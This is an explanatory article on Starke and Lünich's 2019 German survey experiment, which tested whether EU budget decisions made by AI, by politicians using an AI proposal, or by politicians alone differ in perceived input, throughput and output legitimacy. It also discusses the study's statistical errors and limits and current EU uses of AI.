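# Does AI in EU decision-making lower perceived legitimacy? The Starke and Lünich experiment and later evidence

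## Input, throughput and output legitimacy, and why AI might change them

Political legitimacy is the standing that lets a government make binding decisions and expect people to follow them, even people who dislike the result. The European Union (EU), whose 27 member states share a large body of law and a common budget, has faced doubts about its legitimacy for most of its history. EU institutions have responded partly by trying to base their policies on better evidence, and more recently on large-scale data and artificial intelligence (AI). Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested how citizens might respond to this. They asked people in Germany to each judge one of three ways of setting the EU's annual budget: by politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians working from an AI system's proposal. They based their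 questions on a theory of legitimacy that political scientists had refined in earlier debates about the EU.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

"Legitimate" has two senses. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate if there are good reasons to obey it. Philosophers have proposed reasons such as consent, fair treatment and real service to the public, and constitutions turn some of them into law. Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the German constitution grants citizens a right to resist illegitimate government. The second sense, perceived legitimacy, is the extent to which people regard a way of governing as proper and deserving of support. Starke and Lünich take this definition from the political scientist Ted Gurr. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy.

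The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2009) argues in *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity* that perceptions matter in practice because people who believe a government is legitimate will mostly comply with decisions they did not want, so the government needs fewer controls and penalties. Engel adds that a voter cannot check whether her vote changed who sits in parliament, let alone whether it changed a particular law. Her sense of legitimacy therefore rests on trust and on signals such as how officials have treated her or someone close to her.

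A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. If an AI system made the budget, people might distrust a fair and accurate system or mistake a flawed one for an objective one.

### Government by, with and for the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, derives two separate justifications for obedience from Abraham Lincoln's formula of government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, which citizens should obey because the law grew out of preferences they expressed through elections and public debate. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, which citizens should obey because its decisions serve their common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Scharpf also counts protections such as individual rights and independent courts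 as part of output legitimacy, since a majority that plunders a minority is not governing for the people as a whole.

Input and output legitimacy leave out the committee work, drafting and bargaining that take place between the vote and the policy. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, called the missing part throughput legitimacy. It depends on the quality of the process: whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they reached a decision, whether organised groups get a hearing, and whether the process works efficiently. Schmidt describes it as government *with* the people.

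In the EU, citizens supply input legitimacy when they elect the European Parliament, the only major EU institution whose members they choose directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, adds throughput legitimacy when it consults civil-society groups on the laws it drafts. The standard example of output legitimacy is the common market, a benefit that no member state could have produced alone.

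Scholars often assume that input and output legitimacy can substitute for each other, so that good results make up for weak participation and popular approval makes up for poor results. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue that even a careful procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but that a bad procedure can discredit both the vote and the resulting policy.

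Ordinary people may not separate these kinds of legitimacy as sharply as theorists do. Engel describes a laboratory experiment, published with two colleagues in 2024, in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations from a list of ten, and participants could pay for more say over which ones received it. They were willing to pay more to join schemes that offered more influence, and they paid their tax more honestly in those schemes. Most also expected, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they could accept themselves. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mostly to steer the money, rather than for its own sake. If the same is true of the EU budget, survey respondents who say they have no influence over it may partly be complaining about where the money goes.

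### The EU's democratic deficit

Critics say the EU's main weakness is its democratic deficit. Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, collected the usual charges. One is that the European Parliament is too weak. When they wrote, it could amend only part of the budget, and most EU legislation went through a procedure that gave it little more than a power to delay. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 widened the Parliament's powers considerably, including over the budget, though it still cannot initiate legislation. Another charge is that national ministers make EU policy in the Council largely beyond the reach of the parliaments that hold them to account at home, so a government can adopt policies in Brussels that its own parliament would not pass.

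European elections do not fix this, because parties fight them on national issues and voters use them to punish or reward the government of the day. There is also hardly any European public. Scharpf points to the absence of Europe-wide media and parties, and of any Europe-wide contest over the main policy choices. Critics argue that, as a result, EU policy drifts away from what most voters want.

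Andrew Moravcsik and Giandomenico Majone reject much of this, and Follesdal and Hix wrote to answer them. Moravcsik holds that elected national governments still dominate the EU, that its procedures are more open than those of most states, and that its high voting thresholds keep policy near the political centre. Majone disputes the premise that the EU should be democratic in the usual way. He sees it as essentially a regulator that corrects market failures, benefiting some people and harming no one, and he thinks regulators do this better at a distance from elections. Follesdal and Hix reply that a democracy needs rival leaders and programmes for voters to choose between, and that without this contest even a well-run polity is a benevolent kind of authoritarianism.

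This debate is relevant to AI. If EU decisions were purely technical, voters would lose little if AI made them well. But a budget funds some purposes and not others, so even Majone's defence does not easily apply to it.

Most of the charges concern participation and process, so defenders of the EU have pointed to its results. Scharpf credits it with "considerable effectiveness as a regulatory authority", citing the European Central Bank's monetary policy, which politicians cannot override, and competition rules that bind governments as well as firms. In the same article, he says that member states had failed to stop undercutting one another on company tax because EU law requires such wide agreement. The austerity imposed on debtor states during the euro crisis further weakened the case. In *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, de Jongh and Theuns (2017) object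 to any defence based on results, arguing that strong performance makes EU governance desirable but does not make it democratically legitimate.

### What AI might add and what it might take away

The case that AI could strengthen input legitimacy is weak. Software can mine social media for people's policy preferences, which gives officials some idea of public opinion between elections. Engel sees more promise in election campaigns, where AI makes it cheaper to organise a new movement and easier to compare the parties' proposals, though it also helps candidates show each voter only the parts of a programme she will like. Starke and Lünich, however, argue that citizens may have no control over which data a system uses or which criteria it applies. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in the data, so a system can overlook them. The larger worry is that giving authority to an algorithm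 takes it away from elected institutions. In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), they wrote that AI would leave citizen participation "largely obsolete or at least diminished".

AI might improve throughput legitimacy because an algorithm has no party to please or seat to defend, and people commonly think of such systems as objective. It could also, in principle, make the steps from evidence to decision easier to inspect, but in practice those steps may be too complex for even specialists to explain. Citizens then cannot get reasons for a decision and may not know whom to complain to when it goes wrong. Starke and Lünich cite American systems that falsely accused people of fraud or mistakenly cut their disability benefits, which led to lawsuits. Engel concedes that human brains are no more transparent than language models, but people have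 had thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another.

Engel also reports a less obvious problem of process. He and his colleagues gave four language models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the dilemmas, the answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, leaned strongly against the sacrifice, while those from the other three models largely favoured it. Explicit instructions to follow a particular moral theory readily changed the answers of Google's Gemini, changed Mistral's to some degree and barely changed Llama's. Instructions to use utilitarian reasoning had little effect on Claude's. A legislature that drafts rules with such a model may therefore adopt a moral position that nobody voted on and that the private company behind the model has not disclosed.

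The strongest arguments for AI concern output. A system can search more data than any team of officials, and *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (Tretter, 2025) adds that some systems can simulate the consequences of different policies before anyone adopts them. Starke and Lünich's main example is the placement of refugees, where Bansak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that algorithmic assignment would raise employment rates by 40–70% over existing practice. But that task has one agreed and measurable goal. For politics more generally, Tretter warns that simulations can create a false sense of certainty and that leaders may come to treat the system's proposal as the only option.

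König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, explain why success at such tasks may not carry over to politics. A learning algorithm needs a "ground truth", a set of known right answers to learn from. A bank can train a credit-scoring system on past loans because it knows which borrowers defaulted. No such record exists for political choices, since citizens disagree about what a good result would be and may change their minds later. They use democratic politics to work out which goals to pursue, and an algorithm can optimise only once someone has set the goal.

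König and Wenzelburger therefore set two conditions for suitable use. The objectives must be fairly clear and stable, and similar decisions must recur often enough for a system to learn from them. Abortion law is clearly unsuitable. Economic policy is somewhat more suitable, since nearly everyone wants more employment, but it still involves trade-offs with other goals, and each crisis differs from the last. The most suitable decisions concern means, such as which policy instrument will achieve a goal that elected politicians have already set, or where demand for a public service will rise next year. They expect politics to influence even these decisions, and recount how politicians in Milan interfered with a data dashboard about the city before the Expo 2015 world's fair to make the city look good.

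The argument supports using AI for some parts of the EU budget but not others. Forecasting revenue or the effect of a road-building grant looks like a choice of means, but deciding how much should go to farmers and how much to scientific research does not, because data alone cannot settle it. The argument is normative, however, and is little help in predicting how citizens will react. Many may not distinguish between means and goals, or may distrust politicians enough not to care about the distinction.

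### The predictions

Starke and Lünich publicly registered their predictions in advance. They measured output legitimacy as goal attainment (the belief that the decision process can reach its stated policy goals) and decision favourability (how far people accept the decision, agree with it and are satisfied with it). For each measure, they predicted a complete ranking of human decision-making (politicians alone), AI-only decision-making and hybrid decision-making (politicians working from an AI proposal).

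| Measure | Hypotheses | Predicted ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | H1a–c | Human, hybrid, AI-only |
| Throughput legitimacy | H2a–c | Human, hybrid, AI-only |
| Goal attainment | H3a–c | Hybrid, AI-only, human |
| Decision favourability | H4a–c | Hybrid, AI-only, human |

The input ranking follows from how much power elected institutions lose, which is some in the hybrid case and nearly all in the AI-only case. For throughput, Starke and Lünich relied on the opacity of algorithms, the lack of anyone to hold responsible, and Lee's 2018 finding that people think humans do tasks calling for human skills more fairly than algorithms do. They acknowledged contrary evidence from Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), who found more favourable views of algorithms' procedural fairness.

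For output legitimacy, Starke and Lünich reversed the order and predicted that AI would rank above human decision-makers. They expected people to credit AI with insights that officials could not reach unaided, and cited studies in which people rated the results of algorithmic decisions as fairer. They ranked the hybrid highest because they thought citizens would trust AI most when elected institutions supervised it. These output predictions were the more speculative half of the theory, because the earlier studies dealt with decisions about individuals, such as university admissions, where applicants can agree on what is at stake. A budget for the whole EU is a contested choice, and König and Wenzelburger think algorithms are least suited to such choices.

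A survey experiment can test such predictions. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different version of a text, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in answers too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the text caused it. Starke and Lünich report the size of each difference as *r*, converted from Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. For two groups of equal size, the usual conversion is *r* = *g*/√(*g*² + 4). An *r* of 0 means no difference, and by convention about .1 is small and .3 is medium. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for, which is 1% for an *r* of .1 and 9% for an *r* of .3.

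## The 2019 experiment on the EU budget

### The respondents

Starke and Lünich ran the experiment online from 8 to 22 April 2019, a few weeks before that year's European elections. They recruited participants from the SoSci Open Access Panel, a non-commercial German pool of volunteers for academic surveys. Members are unpaid, so they mostly respond out of interest in the topic. Starke and Lünich see this as an advantage because interested people tend to give better answers, but they acknowledge that the panel does not represent the population.

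Starke and Lünich invited 3,000 members, of whom 612 completed the questionnaire. They removed 14 who failed a question about the text's topic and 26 who had answered too quickly. That left 572 people, or 19.1% of those invited, more than the 520 they had calculated they would need. Another 321 people had tried out the texts and questions in pretests.

The participants' average age was 47, 46% were women and 59% had a tertiary education. They were also interested in politics, averaging 3.85 on a five-point scale. Random assignment put 182 in the human group, 204 in the AI-only group and 186 in the hybrid group. The groups did not differ noticeably in age, gender, education or political interest.

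### The three texts

Each respondent read about 250 words adapted from the EU's official website. The text gave the size of the 2018 budget (€160 billion, or about 1% of the EU's annual economic output) and four examples of its uses: transport, energy and communication links between member states; environmental protection; the competitiveness of the European economy; and cooperation between researchers in different countries. A pie chart showed how the 2018 budget was divided among policy areas. Only the closing passage, on who decides how to use the money, differed between the groups. Starke and Lünich included English translations of all three versions in their preprint.

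In the human version, the European Commission drafts the budget and sends it to the national governments and the European Parliament. They debate, negotiate and, if necessary, change it, and the budget is ready once every institution involved has accepted it. This account simplifies the real procedure and, at least in translation, contains one mistake. It places the debate in the European Council, where national leaders meet, instead of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet.

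In the AI-only version, computers at the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, combine all the data available at EU level, including administrative records, economic and social forecasts, and data from business and science. An "Artificial Intelligence" then uses machine learning to work out the optimal division of the money within a few hours. The Court audits the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it. The Parliament and the national governments take no part, and nobody has explicit power to change the figures.

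In the hybrid version, the same computers do the same calculation, but the result is only a proposal. The Commission, the European Council and the Parliament debate it, can change it, and must all accept it. The AI system therefore takes over the Commission's job of drafting.

Starke and Lünich left the criteria for an "optimal" budget out of both AI texts, and say that the wording merely draws on the popular belief that more data give better results than people could reach by themselves. Respondents therefore had to judge a system without knowing its goals, although König and Wenzelburger think the choice of goals is the part of budgeting that an algorithm cannot settle. The human and hybrid versions also differ slightly in wording. Only the human version calls the Parliament "democratically elected", which may have reminded that group of their own vote.

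Starke and Lünich told respondents in the two AI groups that the procedure was only a possible one, and explained the purpose of the research to all respondents at the end.

The experiment used two questions to check whether respondents had noticed the differences between the texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated how automated the process was at an average of 2.11 in the human group, 4.52 in the AI-only group and 4.16 in the hybrid group. For the role of politicians and political institutions, the averages were 4.45, 2.63 and 3.41, respectively. All the differences were statistically significant, so the texts worked as intended. Respondents saw the hybrid process as almost as automated as the AI-only one, and they also rated the role of politicians in it slightly closer to the AI-only process than to the human one.

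### The questions and changes to the plan

Respondents then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree), or chose "don't know".

| Measure | What respondents rated |
|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | All citizens had the opportunity to take part; people like me could voice their opinions; people like me could influence the process |
| Throughput legitimacy | The process was fair; it was satisfactory; it was appropriate |
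| Goal attainment | The process could achieve better transport, energy and communication links; better environmental protection; a more competitive economy; more cross-border research |
| Decision favourability | I accept the decision; I agree with it; it satisfies me |

Respondents' answers to the three statements within each of the input, throughput and favourability measures were consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was .77 for input legitimacy and .88 for the other two. For goal attainment, Starke and Lünich instead took a simple average of the four items, because a budget can achieve one of the goals without the others.

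The items on input legitimacy set a high standard. Few political procedures let *all* citizens take part, and a respondent who votes in every European election could still reasonably disagree that people like her can influence the budget.

Starke and Lünich departed from their preregistered plan in two ways that matter for the analysis. One was to measure throughput legitimacy with three items instead of the planned six. They dropped the items on whether the process was just, reliable and trustworthy, because the shorter measure fitted the statistical model better and the other attitudes in the model also had three items each. Such changes are common, but this one narrows what the throughput result covers. People might consider a computer reliable, so a measure that included reliability could have produced a result more favourable to AI.

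Starke and Lünich also left out three planned control variables: acceptance of technology, political interest and how plausible respondents found the scenario. They argued that the controls were unimportant for testing the hypotheses and that the study had more statistical power without them. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the groups can be compared fairly without these controls. Controlling for plausibility could have distorted the comparison, because the texts themselves may have affected how plausible the scenario seemed. Starke and Lünich do not report whether people found the AI-only budget less plausible than the others, though this would be useful to know.

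### Comparing attitudes across groups

The simplest analysis would average each person's answers and compare the groups. Starke and Lünich used structured means modelling instead, which treats each attitude as something that survey items measure imperfectly. The model for an answer is

*y* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

where *η* is the person's underlying attitude, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the item responds to that attitude, *τ* (the intercept) is the expected answer when the attitude is at zero, and *ε* is error. If *λ* and *τ* are the same in two groups, any difference in their average answers to the item must come from a difference in the average attitude, multiplied by *λ*. The model combines the items to estimate that difference.

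An attitude has no natural zero, so the model can only estimate differences between groups. Researchers therefore fix one group's latent mean at zero and measure the others against it. Starke and Lünich set the human group's mean to zero, so the AI-only group's latent mean of −.494 for input legitimacy is its distance below the human group, not a score on the five-point scale.

The method prevents random error in the items from making differences look smaller than they are. *Improving Between-group Comparisons in IS Research Through the Use of SEM* (Aguirre-Urreta, 2014) gives an example with four items in which the true gap between two groups is 0.5 standard deviations. Comparing summed answers gives a gap of 0.445 if the items are fairly good measures, with loadings of 0.7, and only 0.378 if the loadings are a weaker 0.5.

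The comparison is valid only if the items measure attitudes in the same way in every group, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose some people in the AI groups took "voice their opinions" to include having their data analysed. They might then answer that item differently from people in the human group who felt they had just as much of a say, and the model would count this difference in interpretation as a difference in attitude.

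Starke and Lünich tested for measurement invariance between the groups and found that it did not fully hold. They traced the problem to the item about people like the respondent voicing their opinions, so they let its loading and intercept vary between the groups and kept those of the other items equal. The revised model fitted the data about as well as one without these equality constraints (*p* = .322).

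The published figures leave some doubt about how many items Starke and Lünich released. A model's degrees of freedom count the restrictions it places on the data. The fully equal model had 114. Releasing one item, so that its loading and intercept can differ across three groups, should remove four and leave 110. The final model has 106, as expected if two of the three input items were released. The preprint also inconsistently identifies the second item as the one that varied but the first as the one released.

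This matters because at least two items per attitude should have equal intercepts, according to a rule of thumb cited in *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support*. If only one did, the estimated differences in input legitimacy would depend heavily on that item. The finding probably holds either way, since simple averages of all three items show almost the same gaps between the groups.

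### The results

The table gives the raw averages on the five-point scale, then the differences Starke and Lünich estimated with their model. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the texts had no effect. Starke and Lünich counted values below .05 as significant. Effect sizes appear only for significant differences.

| Measure | Raw averages (human / AI-only / hybrid) | AI-only minus human | Hybrid minus human | Hybrid minus AI-only |
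|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 1.90 / 1.45 / 1.66 | −.494 (*p* < .001, *r* = .25) | −.262 (*p* = .011, *r* = .13) | +.232 (*p* = .009, *r* = .13) |
| Throughput legitimacy | 2.92 / 2.55 / 2.84 | −.346 (*p* < .001, *r* = .19) | −.070 (*p* = .481) | +.276 (*p* = .004, *r* = .15) |
| Goal attainment | 3.37 / 3.18 / 3.31 | −.223 (*p* = .014, *r* = .11) | −.083 (*p* = .383) | +.14 (*p* = .151) |
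| Decision favourability | 3.15 / 2.67 / 3.12 | −.347 (*p* < .001, *r* = .15) | +.025 (*p* = .809) | +.372 (*p* < .001, *r* = .15) |

For goal attainment, the model's averages are 3.37, 3.15 and 3.29. These differ slightly from the raw averages, probably because the model uses a person's other answers to account for any "don't know" responses.

Neither arrangement with AI scored significantly above human decision-making on any measure, but the amount of AI involvement that lowered ratings varied by measure. Input legitimacy ratings fell even when AI only drafted the decision and politicians could still change or reject it. Ratings on the other three measures fell significantly only when the AI system made the decision alone.

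The largest effect was on input legitimacy. An *r* of .25 means that the difference between the human and AI-only texts accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers across those two groups. The hybrid process lowered the rating roughly half as much as the AI-only process did. People already thought they had very little say in the existing procedure, rating it 1.90 out of 5 on average. The AI-only process averaged 1.45, close to the lowest possible score.

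On throughput legitimacy, people rated the AI-only process as less fair, satisfactory and appropriate than the human and hybrid processes, which they rated similarly. Respondents had recognised the hybrid as highly automated, so heavy automation alone was apparently not enough to make the process seem unfair.

The results for output legitimacy went against the predictions, since the AI-only process scored lowest on both goal attainment and favourability. The difference in goal attainment was small (*r* = .11), and the AI-only process did not score significantly below the hybrid. The difference in favourability was clearer. Everyone saw the same pie chart, but people liked the division of money less when they read that an AI system had set it alone.

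Of the 12 predictions, six held:

- All three input predictions (H1a–c) were correct.
- For throughput, the AI-only process scored below both human decision-making (H2a) and the hybrid (H2c), as predicted. The predicted advantage of human decision-making over the hybrid (H2b) did not appear.
- All three goal-attainment predictions (H3a–c) failed. AI-only decision-making was supposed to beat human decision-making (H3a) but scored significantly lower.
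- For favourability, the hybrid beat AI-only decision-making as predicted (H4c), but not human decision-making (H4b). AI-only decision-making was again significantly worse than human decision-making, the opposite of the prediction (H4a).

Starke and Lünich slightly overstate their results when they write that respondents considered AI systems alone unable to achieve the desired goals. The average rating for goal attainment in the AI-only group was above 3, the middle of the scale, so respondents were mildly positive about the AI system, though less so than about politicians. The conclusion that people would not approve of the AI system's decisions fits the data better, because average favourability in the AI-only group was 2.67.

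### Errors in the published figures

The journal article contains several slips, the most important of which concerns throughput legitimacy. Starke and Lünich state that the data supported H2b and contradicted H2c, but their tests show the reverse: human and hybrid decision-making did not differ significantly (*p* = .481), while the hybrid scored above AI-only decision-making (*p* = .004). *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) confirms that this was a slip, as it describes the earlier study as having found no difference in throughput legitimacy between the human and hybrid processes.

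The throughput difference between hybrid and human decision-making is −.070 in the article's text but .070 in its results table. The negative number must be right, since the hybrid's raw average was lower. The table also lists an *r* of .15 for the throughput gap between human and AI-only decision-making and .19 for the smaller gap between AI-only and hybrid. These two values seem to be swapped, because the raw averages imply about .18 and .15 respectively.

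Two decimal points in the text are also wrong. The goal-attainment difference between the AI-only and hybrid groups is given as −.014, but subtracting 3.29 from 3.15 gives −.14. The favourability difference between the human and hybrid groups is given as −.25 in the text but .025 in the table. The table's figure is close to zero, which fits the *p*-value of .809. A difference of .25 would have been about two-thirds the size of the AI-only effect.

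The effect sizes for favourability are harder to explain, because they are smaller than the raw averages imply. Favourability averaged 3.15 for human decision-making and 2.67 for AI-only decision-making, a gap of .48. Dividing this gap by the typical spread of answers, about 1.04, gives a standardised difference of .46, which converts to an *r* of about .22 instead of the published .15. The same calculation for AI-only and hybrid decision-making gives about .21, also published as .15. If the raw averages are correct, the AI-only process lowered acceptance of the budget more than the published effect size suggests, and nearly as much as it lowered input legitimacy.

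The table also shows an *r* of .00 for every comparison that was not significant, although these values are not exactly zero. The raw averages imply an *r* of about .04 for the throughput gap between human and hybrid decision-making, and about .07 for the goal-attainment gap between the hybrid and AI-only groups. Starke and Lünich have made their data public, so other researchers can recalculate these figures.

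## What the experiment can and cannot show

Even with the figures corrected, it is hard to say what caused the differences between the groups. Because participants were assigned at random, the larger differences must come from the texts they read, but those texts differed in more than the use of AI.

### AI or the loss of elected control

In the AI-only text, Starke and Lünich had an AI system set the budget and also removed the power of the European Parliament and the national governments to debate, change or reject it. Respondents who disliked this process may have disliked the AI system, the loss of elected control, or both.

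A fourth text in which unelected human experts, such as economists at the Court of Auditors, set the budget alone could have helped to separate the two explanations. If respondents rated the experts as poorly as the AI system, the exclusion of politicians would be the likely problem. If they rated the experts higher, they would seem to object to AI itself. Starke and Lünich suggest that people see AI systems as even more technocratic and remote from voters than EU politicians, a complaint people could also make about experts. They also suggest that people prefer humans for human tasks, which would favour the experts.

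The hybrid group partly separates the effect of using AI from the effect of removing politicians. The hybrid text replaces the Commission with an AI system as the drafter but leaves the final decision to politicians. The AI-only text keeps the AI system and removes the politicians. The total effect of the AI-only text, compared with the human text, is the sum of the effects of these two changes.

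| Measure | AI drafts the budget | Politicians lose control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −.262 | −.232 | −.494 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −.070 | −.276 | −.346 |
| Goal attainment | −.083 | −.140 | −.223 |
| Decision favourability | +.025 | −.372 | −.347 |

All of the loss in favourability and about four-fifths of the loss in throughput legitimacy came with the second step. People apparently minded an AI system's involvement much less than the removal of politicians who could overrule it. For input legitimacy, the two steps mattered about equally. However, the experiment only tested politicians handing control to an AI system, so it cannot show whether people would have reacted less strongly if politicians had handed it to experts.

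The text about the human process also described the real procedure, while respondents in the AI groups knew that theirs was hypothetical. People may prefer what already exists. But the hybrid process was hypothetical too, and it scored close to the human one on everything except input legitimacy, so that preference alone probably does not explain the AI-only ratings.

### Wording and the hybrid effect

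The drop in input legitimacy under the hybrid process was small enough that differences in wording could matter. Only the human text uses the phrase "democratically elected" and mentions the member states' governments. The input questions were about having a say, so these reminders that citizens have representatives may account for some of the drop.

On the other hand, the respondents were interested in politics and answered a few weeks before a European election, so most of them probably knew that voters elect the Parliament. Politicians could change or reject the draft in both processes, yet respondents rated their role a full point lower in the hybrid one. The AI system's drafting role may explain this gap, or the different descriptions of the Parliament may have contributed. Using the same description in both texts would have ruled out the second possibility.

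### What the input questions measured

The input questions were about citizens' influence, which differed between the texts. In the AI-only text, no elected body had any influence over the figures, so a respondent with no objection to AI could truthfully answer that citizens had no influence. Part of the AI-only effect on input legitimacy may therefore reflect careful reading of the text rather than an objection to AI.

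The hybrid result is more informative because citizens had the same formal rights in the human and hybrid processes. In both, they elected the Parliament, which could change the draft. The AI system replaced the Commission as drafter, but citizens do not directly elect the Commission. If the wording did not cause the result, respondents must have inferred from the AI system's role that they had less of a say.

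In the preprint, Starke and Lünich concluded that people saw existing EU arrangements as the "most democratic". In the journal article, they changed this to "most participatory and accessible for citizens". The new wording fits the input questions better, because those questions did not cover other reasons people may consider a process democratic, such as that courts can review it or that voters can remove those responsible. But in the article's discussion, Starke and Lünich still write that people see using AI to assist or replace politicians as "less democratic than the status quo".

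Even the human process averaged only 1.90 for input legitimacy, so AI lowered a rating that was already low. Such low scores can also hide part of an effect, because people who would have given the human process the lowest rating could not rate an AI process any lower. The human average was .90 above the minimum, the AI-only average was half that distance above it, and the hybrid average was just under three-quarters. AI might reduce input legitimacy more where people feel they have a real say, as in some local budgets, but the experiment offers no evidence on this.

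Starke and Lünich also take the 1.90 as support for the view that the EU lacks legitimacy. They did not ask the same questions about the German federal budget, so we cannot know whether respondents felt less heard in EU politics than in German politics.

### Whether "no difference" means equal

The hybrid and human processes did not differ significantly on throughput legitimacy, goal attainment or favourability. Starke and Lünich go further in their discussion, claiming that people see AI systems under democratic scrutiny as being "as legitimate as the existing policy-making process". Their own result for input legitimacy contradicts this. On the other measures, the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

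A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. Starke and Lünich did not publish intervals for these differences, but their *p*-values are enough to calculate approximate ones. For throughput legitimacy, a *p*-value of .481 means the difference of −.070 is about 0.705 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is .070 / 0.705, or about .099. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −.070 ± .195. The same method gives the other two intervals.

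| Measure | Hybrid minus human | Approximate 95% interval | AI-only minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput legitimacy | −.070 | −.27 to +.12 | −.346 |
| Goal attainment | −.083 | −.27 to +.10 | −.223 |
| Decision favourability | +.025 | −.18 to +.23 | −.347 |

The hybrid process could therefore have lowered throughput legitimacy by as much as it lowered input legitimacy (−.262). The scales of the two measures differ, but the raw averages and the spread of answers lead to the same conclusion. For goal attainment, the interval includes a loss as large as the AI-only one. The evidence is better for favourability, where any loss was probably no more than about half the AI-only loss.

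The experiment does not establish that AI drafting harms only input legitimacy. Starke and Lünich did not test whether the hybrid process lowered input legitimacy more than throughput legitimacy. To show that two processes are practically equal, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out larger ones. Narrowing the confidence interval for the difference in throughput legitimacy to ±.10 would have taken about 700 people per group, nearly four times the actual group size.

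### Twelve comparisons

Running many tests increases the chance of a false positive. If the texts had no effect, 12 tests at the .05 level would produce 0.6 significant results on average. Starke and Lünich found eight, so chance cannot plausibly explain them all, but it could explain one or two.

The strict Bonferroni correction for multiple testing divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .004 here. The AI-only process still scores significantly below the human one on input legitimacy, throughput legitimacy and favourability, and below the hybrid on favourability. The throughput gap between AI-only and hybrid (*p* = .004) is borderline. The AI-only process's lower goal attainment compared with the human process (*p* = .014) is no longer significant, and neither are the hybrid's differences in input legitimacy from the human process (*p* = .011) and the AI-only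 process (*p* = .009).

Starke and Lünich can reply that they predicted the hybrid's loss of input legitimacy before they collected the data, so they did not pick it out afterwards. The correction may also be too strict. If the three input comparisons count as a separate question, the threshold is .017 and the result is significant. All eight results are also significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant findings. Starke and Lünich cannot use their predictions to defend the result for goal attainment, because it was the opposite of what they predicted.

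The hybrid's effect on input legitimacy is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The same calculation from the *p*-value gives an interval from about −.46 to −.06, and the wording may have contributed to the effect. A new experiment is a better check than any correction, and Lünich and colleagues' 2026 study of wind power provides one.

### Other people, other decisions, other AI

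The volunteers were unusually well educated. Starke and Lünich expect that this slightly raised ratings of the existing EU process, because educated people tend to view the EU more favourably. They add that the volunteers may also have known more about digital technology than most Germans, which could have affected how much they trusted an algorithm. These biases could make the gap between human and AI decision-making larger or smaller than in the wider population.

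Results may also differ by country. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 poll in which 43% of Dutch and 19% of Portuguese respondents supported letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Germans were more favourable than the European average to both this idea and the EU.

Nobody was proposing to let an AI system set the EU budget, so respondents had little reason to think through the consequences. Starke and Lünich defend the scenario with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but that once they are clear, the technology may be too widespread to regulate easily. This is a good reason to study unlikely arrangements, but people may still react differently to a real one. The favourability questions were especially artificial because the pie chart showed the actual 2018 budget, so a careful reader in the AI-only group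 might have wondered which decision to judge.

The experiment also took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Respondents read about "high-performance computers" that process large data sets, and many had probably never knowingly used an AI system for their own work. People who now use chatbots may trust AI more because it has helped them, or less because they have seen its mistakes.

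### How EU institutions use AI now

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) describes GPT@EC, a generative AI tool open to all Commission staff. They can use it to draft texts, summarise documents and write code, according to the Commission's *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool GPT@EC* (2024). Slides from the EU staff union USF (2026) describe work on policy assistants and on a system that lets several AI agents cooperate in support of GPT@EC. According to the Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it is also developing software to find overlaps and gaps in EU law, but is keeping its impact assessments and public consultations.

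In its *Estimates of revenue and expenditure for the financial year 2027* (2026), the European Parliament welcomes €1 million of investment in AI and calls for greater use of it, with safeguards. About a fifth of the Parliament's staff already use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. Several committee chairs have raised concerns that members and their assistants rely on AI to draft amendments, which occasionally cite laws that do not exist.

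None of these uses comes close to the AI-only scenario, and they also differ from the hybrid one, in which an AI system calculates a complete budget and everyone knows it. In practice, people use AI for parts of their work, often informally. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, found that civil servants across Europe move between official tools and commercial ones. Officials could be using AI to help write the drafts that politicians debate, so the human text may no longer describe the status quo accurately.

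One planned use of AI is closer to the concerns behind the input questions. In a 2024 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described a tool to filter, summarise and translate hundreds of thousands of public comments on EU policies. Staff would check its output against the original comments. The budget experiment cannot show whether such a tool is more likely to help officials take in more opinions or to convince people that nobody reads what they write.

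### Should AI assist politicians but not replace them?

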